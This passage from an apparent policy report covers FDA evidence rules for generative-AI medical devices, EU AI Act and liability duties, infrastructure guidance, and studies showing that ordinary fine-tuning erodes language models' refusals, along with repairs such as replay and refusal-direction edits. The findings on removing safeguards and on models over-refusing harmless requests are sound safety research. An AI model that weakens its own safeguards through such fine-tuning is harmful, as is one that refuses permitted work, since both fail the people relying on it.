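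The FDA's partial answer is to compare the device with people, which could mean the agreed view of a panel of qualified clinicians or the performance of a typical clinician. The agency also asks whether the device should sometimes be compared with the care a patient would get without it, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. A triage tool that misses 3% of emergencies would be worse than a nurse who misses 2%, but it could still be much better than leaving patients to wait in order of arrival.

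Clinicians' miss rate can serve as the pass mark in the rule of three. Suppose nurses miss 2% of emergencies. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer, a tester needs about 150 emergencies without a single miss. This is harsh on a tool that really is better, since one that misses 1% would pass only 22% of the time. A test with 1,000 emergencies that allows up to 12 misses is much fairer. The better tool passes about 80% of the time, while one that misses 2% still passes less than 5% of the time.

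If one patient in 50 is an emergency, shadow deployment would have to cover 50,000 patients to collect 1,000 emergencies, which would take 250 days at a hospital that sees 200 patients a day. Several hospitals together could collect them faster. Past records could supply more emergencies immediately, but with the weaknesses of retrospective evaluation. The FDA acknowledges that such studies may not fit the usual statistical designs and asks how manufacturers should decide how large to make them.

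The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears that requirements will jump at the boundaries between categories, whatever the amounts. Suppose the FDA wanted 300 test answers for moderate consequences and 30,000 for severe ones. A manufacturer near the boundary could avoid 29,700 test answers by describing its product a little differently. At five minutes per answer, that would save clinicians nearly 2,500 hours of checking. The Chamber warns that companies would design products around the boundary instead of the actual risk. It wants requirements to rise gradually and to account for safeguards.

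Older safety schemes have jumps too, such as the one between levels D and C for aviation software. Categories are convenient because a regulator can set a fixed list of work for each one. The jumps do less harm if there is a reliable way to decide which category a product belongs in. Aviation uses a separate safety assessment to decide this. The FDA's grid doesn't yet have an equivalent, so the Chamber's request for clear criteria seems more urgent than its request for smoother steps. A formula like the proportional rule would remove the jumps, but people would then argue about the exact severity of each error.

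### A confidential file about the model

So far all of this work falls to the product builder. A proposed *Foundation Model Device Master File* would let the foundation model's developer send confidential information to the FDA, which already accepts master files about components and materials. In Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares the idea to the gel capsule around a drug. The capsule's maker may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug company, but the FDA needs it to assess the drug.

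According to Hall Render, the file could contain

- the model's architecture and where its training data came from
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- its safeguards
- commitments about updates, and whether customers can get logs for an audit.

With the developer's permission, a device manufacturer could refer to the file in its own application. FDA reviewers would then read the file alongside the manufacturer's evidence. If 20 manufacturers used the same model, the developer could explain it once, and reviewers wouldn't have to piece together 20 incomplete accounts.

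Submitting a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each manufacturer would still have to show that its own device was safe and effective, because a file about a model can't establish how a device will behave with particular prompts and patients. Breda and colleagues found that symptom checkers built on the same model differed in accuracy.

The file would be most useful for facts that only the developer knows. If it showed that the training data included the questions from a public medical benchmark, a reviewer could disregard a device's high score on that benchmark. If it showed that the model often made mistakes with children's doses, the reviewer could ask for more tests of them. Such information would help direct the builder's tests but wouldn't replace many of them.

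A master file goes to the regulator, and the device manufacturer may never see it, whereas a carmaker reads the safety manual for a component. In the example of children's doses, the manufacturer might not learn of the weakness until it had finished the design and the FDA asked for more tests. A developer could avoid this by giving its customers a shorter version that lists the known failures and keeping the trade secrets in the confidential file.

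The larger weakness is that filing would be voluntary. The FDA refers to developers' "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful anyway. Innolitics thinks a good file could help a developer win medical customers. That might be enough when several developers compete for the same manufacturers. Until then, the proposal divides the work unevenly, because a manufacturer would have to produce evidence to sell its device, while the developer could choose whether to help.

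### Testing less before sale and watching more afterwards

The FDA is also considering whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declines in performance. It might also have to repeat the benchmarks after changes to the model.

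Innolitics considers this the most important idea in the paper. A study before sale covers one version of the product and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring during real use can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has campaigned for the change since 2024 and sells this kind of work, but its argument about unpredicted failures is sound because real use includes a mix of cases that tests lack.

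Lenz is less confident that the FDA will go through with it. Under its existing guidance, the agency can already use data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to do so. It is trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use while exempt from needing authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

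Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached patients. The triage tool gives a million answers a year, of which one in 1,000 is dangerous. If clinicians reviewed a random 3,000 answers a month, they would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous answer, but patients would already have received about 83 that month. Reviewing 3,000 answers in a shadow deployment would take the same 250 hours of clinicians' time without exposing patients to the dangerous answers. Monitoring makes more sense when errors are mild, or so rare that no feasible study would find them.

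In comments on an earlier FDA request, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that AI models that don't change by themselves may be lower-risk and may not need monitoring, according to MedTech Dive. But a fixed model can still become less accurate when the conditions it is used in change. If a new infection spreads with unfamiliar symptoms, a triage tool that was safe last year may start to miss emergencies.

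### Whom the hospitals want to hold responsible

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice conflicted, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The idea that evidence should depend on risk is not especially controversial. Both the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Chamber, whose members include foundation model developers, device manufacturers and hospitals, called for risk-based oversight. There is more disagreement about who should do the work.

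In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the makers of the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. "Developers" in that headline most naturally means the companies that build the devices, not necessarily those that train the underlying models. Providers took the same position on the earlier request, saying that manufacturers were responsible for monitoring AI devices.

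The difference matters whenever the developer and the manufacturer are separate companies. A manufacturer that rents a model can test its device but can't inspect the training data, so a rule that held only the manufacturer responsible would make it answer for faults it has little means of finding. The manufacturer could use its contract with the developer to demand information about the model and notice of changes to it, as Hall Render advises, but a small manufacturer may not have the bargaining power to get them.

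Hospitals also can't hand over all of the testing, because a device may work well in one hospital and badly in another. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, a committee member asked whether poor results at one site should lead to a full recall. In response, Dr Dreyer suggested that the FDA consider giving local users responsibilities, including validation at each site. A hospital knows things the manufacturer doesn't, such as which languages its patients speak and how many nurses are on duty at night. It could run a short test on its own cases and leave the large studies to the manufacturer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has asked how to divide monitoring between manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies, but the agency hasn't proposed an answer.

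Patients could contribute too, if they knew when AI was involved. At the same 2024 meeting, a patient speaker named Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told when AI was used in their care, MedTech Dive reported. Cordovano wanted patients to be able to give structured feedback as users of these devices. In triage, such feedback could inform hospitals of outcomes they would otherwise miss. A hospital that sends someone home may never hear that they collapsed the next day and went to a different emergency department, and a follow-up message would be a cheap way to find out.

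## How European law and infrastructure guidance divide the duties

The FDA is still asking how developers and product builders should share the work, but the European Union already has a law that divides it. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models that depend mostly on how capable the model is. It sets separate duties for the AI systems that companies build with those models, based on what each system is for. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a simplification law, changed some of these duties and postponed others.

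Under the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The developer is therefore the provider of the model, and the product builder is normally the provider of the system. A *deployer* uses a system in its work, as the hospital and the water utility do, so a builder is a deployer only if it also runs its own product.

| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties |
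|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, inform builders, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Maker of the triage tool | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, control data quality, test and document the tool, make human oversight possible, complete a conformity assessment |
| Hospital | Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, report serious incidents |
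| Streaming service | Provider and deployer of a low-risk system | Be open about the use of AI |

### What the developer must document

The Act's duties on model developers have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission (2025) explained them in guidelines published that July. The developer must keep a technical file on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give it to regulators on request. It must also prepare separate documents for companies that want to build on the model. The Act expressly requires evaluation results only in the regulators' file, so the maker of the triage tool may learn what the model can do without learning how well it did in tests.

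The developer of a model that poses *systemic risk* must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission counts risks to safety and fundamental rights, and loss of control over the model, as systemic. A developer can't remove a model from this class by pointing to its safeguards. Under IEC 61508, by contrast, the mechanical limiter at the water plant lowered the integrity level that the shut-off valve needed.

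Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models itself or order their recall, and builders can complain to it about a developer. Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both documentation duties.

The Act leaves it to whoever sells a triage tool, not the developer of the underlying model, to find out whether the model overlooks heart attacks.

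### Which products count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become high-risk. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product-safety law, as many medical devices do. It may also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex III includes triage of emergency patients, so a triage tool that is also a medical device may qualify both ways, in which case its maker follows the assessment procedure for medical devices.

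Article 9 of the Act requires the maker to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the intended purpose, and then to test against them. The Act gives no numbers, so the maker has to choose a tolerable rate of missed emergencies. The rule of three then gives the minimum number of tests.

The hospital's duties come mainly from Article 26. The hospital must oversee and monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if there is reason to think that normal use is dangerous. Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to test the tool on its own cases before using it.

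Almost none of this applies to the film feature. For everyday uses the main obligation is transparency, which *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* (Wery, 2026) describes as not passing off an AI's work as a person's. The streaming service must also take some steps to help its staff understand AI, but need not bring them to a particular level of understanding. The developer's duties still apply to the model behind the feature.

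General assistants are a harder case because their makers often advertise them for almost anything. Under the draft guidelines, a company that presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses is treated as intending them, so the system counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the assistant triaging patients. This approach is sensible for a product with no single intended use, because the company must either rule out high-risk uses or accept responsibility for them. The guidelines won't be binding, however, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

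An operator can also become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank emergency patients would take on all of a provider's duties for that triage tool.

### What the developer must pass on

The hospital in that example would need help from the company that sold it the assistant. The 2026 law requires the original provider to give a new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear and consistent exclusion therefore protects the seller from both high-risk status and the duty to help. If the hospital ignores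 the exclusion, it has all the duties and no right to assistance under this rule.

The maker of the triage tool is in a better position if it buys the model openly for that purpose, because a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must sign a written agreement with the system's provider specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Breaking either of these rules can now lead to a fine.

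The written agreement helps a builder more than the FDA's proposed master file would, because it is compulsory and the information goes to the company that has to design the tests. But the two companies negotiate the details, which again favours a large developer over a small device maker. The rule also covers general-purpose models released under open-source licences, even though a developer that publishes its weights may never hear from most of the companies that use them.

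### The one-third threshold

A builder that fine-tunes a model creates a version the developer never tested. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the builder becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A builder that becomes the provider must document its modification and, if the original model posed systemic risk, also take on the duties for providers of such models.

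The Commission itself says that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and a rough calculation shows how far below it an ordinary fine-tune falls. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in the model multiplied by the amount of training data. When a builder retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same before and after, so it cancels out:

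share of original computation ≈ fine-tuning data ÷ original training data

Suppose the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The builder of the triage tool fine-tunes it three times over on 10,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 30 million tokens. The threshold is 5 trillion, about 167,000 times as many. Even a fine-tune that used 1% of the original training computation would reach only about a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet fine-tuning on a small dataset can weaken a model's safeguards.

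The Commission defends a relative threshold by arguing that any given modification takes more computation on a larger model. That is a good reason for the limit to grow with the number of parameters, but it doesn't explain why the limit should also grow with the amount of original training data. If a developer trains a model of the same size on twice as much data, the builder can fine-tune twice as much before becoming a provider, even though the fine-tuning is no safer.

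The threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still decide that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But a builder that relies on the number would see no reason to check. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines say who must update the documentation after a smaller change. Responsibility seems to stay with the developer, although the Act doesn't require the builder to tell the developer what it changed. Orrick suggests that developers require this disclosure in their contracts, along with audit rights and limits on fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether several small modifications add up. The Commission says that when a developer fine-tunes a model on its own computers at a customer's request, control of the weights may help determine which of them counts as having made the change.

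The gap matters less for triage, because the tool's maker must show that the finished system is safe however little it fine-tuned the model. The gap is wider for products outside the high-risk list. If the streaming service fine-tunes the model on film reviews and the model becomes more willing to explain how to make explosives, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the service to run any safety tests.

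Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the computation threshold with an assessment of whether the change creates or increases risk. They also recommend testing the original and modified models together. This would be a better rule because it accounts for the effects of fine-tuning as well as the amount. It would also cost more to apply, because someone has to run the tests, whereas a builder can get its computation figure from a bill.

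### The postponed dates

The simplification law postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A triage tool that falls into both categories would seem to face the earlier date.

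The Act's duties that depend on what a product is for have been postponed, so the Act binds the developer of the model but not yet the maker of the high-risk product. Medical-device law still applies to the triage tool.

Systems already on the market before the deadline don't have to meet the new requirements until their design changes significantly. For example, a maker that sells the first unit of a triage tool before the deadline can keep selling the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, which would give builders a reason to keep an old model when a safer one is available.

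### Liability when software injures someone

The AI Act sets duties in advance, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation after harm occurs. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

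The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built it into the product and it made the product defective. A foundation model inside a triage tool would probably count as a component. If the model had learned a wrong dose, the patient could claim against the model's developer, the tool's maker or both. If the model was sound but the tool's maker had prompted it to ignore chest pain, the developer could defend itself by showing that the fault lay in the product's design.

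These two cases are often hard to tell apart from outside. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the victim. Both companies therefore have reason to keep good records of what they tested.

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that this rule should cover anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model, and that the same companies should count as new providers under the AI Act and new manufacturers under the directive. Matching the two categories makes sense with their own test, but with the one-third threshold alone, hardly any company that fine-tunes a model would count as its manufacturer.

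The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. People made ill by over-chlorinated water could therefore have a claim. The utility would have no claim for damage to a pump it uses only for its business, and nobody has a claim over a dull film.

### Sector and harm at the water plant

The AI Act lists critical infrastructure among its high-risk areas, but it also considers the harm a product can do. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed area is high-risk. In employment, for example, software that allocates office space isn't high-risk, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026).

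For infrastructure, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) draws three conditions from the draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component, it must help run digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and a government must have designated the operator as a critical entity. A pressure sensor in a water system qualifies, but a tool that predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance doesn't, as long as separate safety systems keep working.

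That proviso follows harm quite closely, much as a SIL does. The assistant at the water plant is harder to classify. The draft excludes systems that merely inform or support staff, so it would seem to exclude an assistant that explains alarms. But under the simplification law, adopted after the draft, a system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health. On a natural reading, an assistant that recommends chlorine doses is a safety component if nothing else at the plant would stop an overdose, but not if the plant has an independent limiter.

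The third condition corresponds less closely to harm. A city utility and a small-town utility might use the same assistant with the same safeguards. If only the city's utility is a critical entity, only its assistant counts as high-risk, even though each town resident faces the same danger as each city resident. Governments consider how many people depend on a service when they designate critical entities, so the rule makes some sense as a way of reducing total harm. But it protects individuals much less equally than the FDA's grid, which ignores the number of users.

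The larger departure from engineering practice is that the law classes a function only as high-risk or not. A function that would need SIL 1 and one that would need SIL 4 can both be high-risk, and they then face the same duties. Any difference in rigour has to come from the test thresholds the builder chooses. The Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses that lawmakers overlooked, but this doesn't grade the ones already listed.

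### What infrastructure agencies advise

Operators that fall outside the Act can still use voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps and valves at a water plant.

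The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings because the models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false answers. The agencies note that operators typically use language models for business tasks, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machinery. They also tell operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

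An assistant that explains an alarm doesn't formally make a safety decision, but its explanation in effect determines the decision if the person on duty can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. The guidance partly addresses this by recommending that operators train staff to check AI outputs against other sensors or their own senses, and to keep up the skills needed to run the plant by hand. At the water plant, someone would measure the chlorine before acting on the assistant's advice.

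For testing, the agencies recommend moving closer to the real plant in stages:

1. The operator starts on equipment set aside for tests, where simple simulations allow quick repetition.
2. It moves on to realistic systems that aren't in service, including physical controllers.
3. Only after enough testing there does it continue on the live plant.

The operator also sets minimum performance limits for the AI, and returns to conventional automation or manual control when the AI falls below them. The agencies would restrict active control by AI without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. They would prefer that the plant send data out to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent connection into the plant.

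These steps cover how an operator should test, but not how much. In a worked example about predicting generator failures, the agencies say false alarms should be "rare" but don't give a rate, although they do set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. They also note that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing. An operator that wants a number has to take it from its own safety analysis, as it would for a valve.

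The agencies say operators should negotiate contracts that disclose which AI features a product contains, where its models run and who supplied them. Operators should also be able to switch AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection. The agencies also want vendors to tell customers when they discover signs that their AI can give improper advice. This request resembles aviation's rule on sharing fault reports, but it works only if the vendor knows where the fault came from. If the fault is in the model, the vendor may need the model's developer to tell it.

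## Whether verification survives fine-tuning and updates

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safety training even when no one intends it to. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average, as Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

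If fine-tuning always damaged a model's safeguards, a developer's safety tests would apply only to the model it released, and every builder that fine-tuned would have to test from the start. Builders could reuse most of the developer's evidence if the damage were rare or easy to undo. Later experiments have found results ranging from almost no damage to a near-total loss of refusals.

### How much safety ordinary fine-tuning removes

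To test how stable the effect is, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from each collection, making five passes through the data. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. They tested 150 versions, including those from a further experiment on the cause, on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 requests that a safe model should refuse.

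With both models and both collections, fine-tuning substantially raised the share of these requests that the model fulfilled. The size of the increase depended on details that should not matter. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests depending on the random seed, a difference of about 40 requests. One version even refused a racist request and scolded the user, then complied when the researchers ran the same request again.

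A test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. A builder that fine-tunes again, even on the same data with the same settings, has a new model to test. A single run of a test may also give a lucky result.

Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, found much smaller losses. The study adapted three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to medical, legal or financial questions, then put 200 harmful requests from HarmBench to each. The table shows the share that each model did not refuse, averaged over three seeds:

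| Model | Before | After medical data | After legal data | After financial data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| TinyLlama 1B | 100% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

TinyLlama refused no requests before fine-tuning, so its refusal rate could not fall. Gemma's failure rate rose nearly eightfold after medical training, though it is still low. Gemma's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, also fell by 6.9 points after medical training, whereas legal and financial training each raised Llama's score by about 2 points.

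An earlier version of the study wrongly reported that Llama answered 70% of harmful requests after legal training; the corrected figure was 10%. The scoring program identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't" and missed those written with a curly apostrophe. A builder could easily make the same mistake, so someone should read a sample of the answers before acting on a large change.

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on ordinary data did hardly any damage to models' safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on 1,000 everyday examples, and an AI judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). On AdvBench, the average scores were 1.04, 1.13 and 1.00, respectively. The study also found that some data with no harmful content can weaken safeguards considerably, so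 a builder can't establish that a fine-tuned model is safe just by screening the training data.

At the other extreme, *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B answered 66% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 5,000 school maths problems. The model answered 46% after training on programming tasks and 6% after training on the sentiment of film reviews.

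Two differences might explain the gap between these studies' results. Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves with 10,000 examples, while *Safety Offset Learning* started from models that their developers had already made safe. Alssum and colleagues also fine-tuned on at least five times as much data. If the first difference is the main one, builders that start from a model with thorough safety training face less risk than the 66% figure indicates.

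Almost all of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, because researchers can fine-tune such models cheaply and inspect the results. Many commercial products use much larger models that the developer fine-tunes on its own computers at the customer's request. Fraser and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the fine-tuned versions fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. They infer that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, and the service's log included a reference to a safety evaluation. A developer that hosts fine-tuning can apparently keep some of its own safety evidence valid, though the customer can't see how.

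### Medical training and medical judgement

The maker of the triage tool might prefer a model that someone else has already adapted to medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 such models with the general models they came from. This was part of a test of 72 models, each of which controlled a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients. The robot had 11 skills, such as moving to a place and picking up an object.

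Each of the 72 models received 270 instructions that it could not follow without violating the American Medical Association's ethical principles, such as an instruction to ignore an emergency alarm. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the models' plans. On average, the models violated the principles in 54.4% of cases.

Medical training made no clear difference overall. Seven of the 14 medical models violated the principles less often than their general counterparts, and the average rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference well within what chance could produce. But the UltraMedical models improved, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models got worse. The small version of Google's MedGemma got worse and the large version got better. A builder therefore can't tell from medical training alone whether a model has become safer or less safe.

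Two other tests are less favourable to medical models:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests models in three-turn conversations in Japanese, compared two Qwen3 models with their medical versions. The smaller model's safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50, and the larger model lost even more.
- *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical queries to a wide range of models. It concluded that medical fine-tuning doesn't reliably improve safety and may make harmful answers easier to act on.

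All of these tests mainly measure whether a model refuses requests it should refuse, so, like GovTech's refusal score, they are a poor proxy for safe triage. A fine-tuned model could stop refusing some of these requests and still triage as well as before, or it could keep refusing them all and start missing heart attacks.

Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, came closer to what a triage tool needs. They gave seven models clinical cases in a tidy form, then again as real patients might tell them, with irrelevant details, strong emotion or events out of order. In one set of 40 cases, the patient contradicted the objective findings, for instance by denying any drinking when blood tests indicated liver damage from alcohol. The results for Qwen3-8B and a version with medical fine-tuning were:

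| | Qwen3-8B | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the tidy case | 33 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Correct answers reversed when the patient contradicted the findings | 9 of 33 (27%) | 14 of 28 (50%) |

The medical version started with fewer correct answers than the original and reversed a larger share of them, 50% compared with 27%. With so few cases, that difference could be chance, and one pair of models can't show what medical training usually does. GPT-5, a far larger model, also reversed 27% of its correct answers, so the weakness doesn't come only from fine-tuning. Still, the medical version did worse than the original on every safety measure in the study, and a refusal benchmark would not have shown that.

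Testing on tidy cases would have missed most of it too. Five of the seven models got 39 of 40 right on a tidy test of which problem was most urgent. A builder who re-tests its own model on cases like these may pass one that has become worse at taking account of what patients say.

### Why safety training comes loose

One explanation for why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety is forgetting. When a neural network learns a new task, it changes weights that an old task also relies on, and without practice it gets worse at the old task. On this view, refusing harmful requests is one such old task. Fraser and colleagues tested what causes the loss by fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions. Its safety declined only slightly, far less than when it was fine-tuned on answers that people had written. The damage therefore seems to come from the new content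 rather than from the process of fine-tuning.

A second explanation is that safety training acts mainly on the first words of an answer. A model that begins with "I can't help with that" will usually go on to refuse, so safety training can succeed by changing little beyond the opening. Paramkusham cites later work by Qi and colleagues that found safety training is often this shallow. Ordinary fine-tuning examples nearly all begin by answering the question, so training on them changes the opening words, where safety training has most of its effect.

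The third explanation is that the changes that improve performance on the task overlap with those that affect safety. A model's weights can be thought of as a point in a space with billions of dimensions, and training moves that point. If the direction that improves the task were at right angles to every direction that affects safety, fine-tuning would not change safety. Paramkusham also cites a study by Ponkshe and colleagues, who could not separate the directions that matter for safety from those that matter for general ability.

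Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, measured this movement while a model trained. They first found an unsafe direction V in the space of weights, along which the model became less safe the further they moved it. After each step t of fine-tuning, they calculated how far the weights θ had moved that way from their starting point:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

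As Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples from Dolly, p rose steadily, although the training did not target V. The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 as p rose from 0 to 6. After that, p rose more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A builder that fine-tunes a little more every month could therefore see small drops in the score over several re-tests and then a very large drop in the next.

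In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests, but that fine-tuning disrupts a narrow pathway between what it recognises and what it writes. In their experiments, training on just 100 ordinary examples could make refusals collapse while general ability declined only mildly, and a few safety examples could restore the refusals. Their explanation fits this evidence better than complete forgetting does, since a few examples would hardly be enough to teach the whole skill again. The results also show that the amount of training is a poor guide to the risk, because 100 examples are far below the European one-third threshold.

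### What repairs recover

If fine-tuning makes a model forget, an obvious remedy is to keep it practising. Alssum and colleagues borrowed several methods from continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without losing old ones. The best-balanced one was dark experience replay. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some safety examples x together with z, the scores that the safe model gives to each possible next word. Fine-tuning then minimises

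error on the new task + λ × ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the model's current scores for the stored examples and λ sets how much the old behaviour counts. The researchers needed only 250 stored examples for 5,000 new ones. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| New task | Harmful requests answered, ordinary fine-tuning | With replay | Score on the new task, ordinary → replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 66.0% | 0.5% | 24.8% → 22.0% |
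| Film review sentiment | 6.2% | 0.7% | 95.4% → 94.4% |
| Programming | 46.4% | 0.5% | 20.7% → 18.9% |

Replay restored almost all of the lost refusals but lowered performance by one to three points. It may also make a model too cautious. In other runs, where the training data included some harmful material, models with replay refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% without it. A patient who reports taking too many pills may sound dangerous in the same way, so the maker of a triage tool would have to test for such refusals.

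Paramkusham tried a similar method, which replayed the text of the safety examples without the stored scores, but the share of harmful requests that models didn't refuse rose by about 10 points on average. Results also varied widely with the random seed. For Gemma with financial data, three seeds gave rates of 2%, 15% and 69.5%. The examples were probably part of the problem, since they came from a public collection in which most of the approved answers are helpful replies, not refusals. Training on such examples alone raised Gemma's rate from 1.5% to 24.5%. Two other remedies in the study had little effect on refusals, and one of them made Gemma less truthful.

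Alssum and colleagues replayed examples from the model's original safety training. A developer has those examples, but a builder usually has to use public substitutes, as Paramkusham did. Repair by replay is therefore easiest for a developer that fine-tunes models for its customers.

A builder that has the weights could instead try a method from Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*. It needs no further training. The researchers compare the original model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, and the average difference gives a *refusal direction*, r. They then edit one layer of the fine-tuned model so that its output h becomes

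h′ = h + βr

The number β is large when the activity resembles what harmful requests produce and close to zero otherwise, so the edit should mostly leave harmless conversations alone. The researchers tested it on five models that others had adapted to medicine, law or finance, using harmful requests from the same field:

| Model | Field | Harmful requests answered before the repair | After |
|---|---|---|---|
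| Llama-2 7B | Medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama-2 7B | Law | 17.0% | 6.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | Finance | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Finance | 71.8% | 7.0% |

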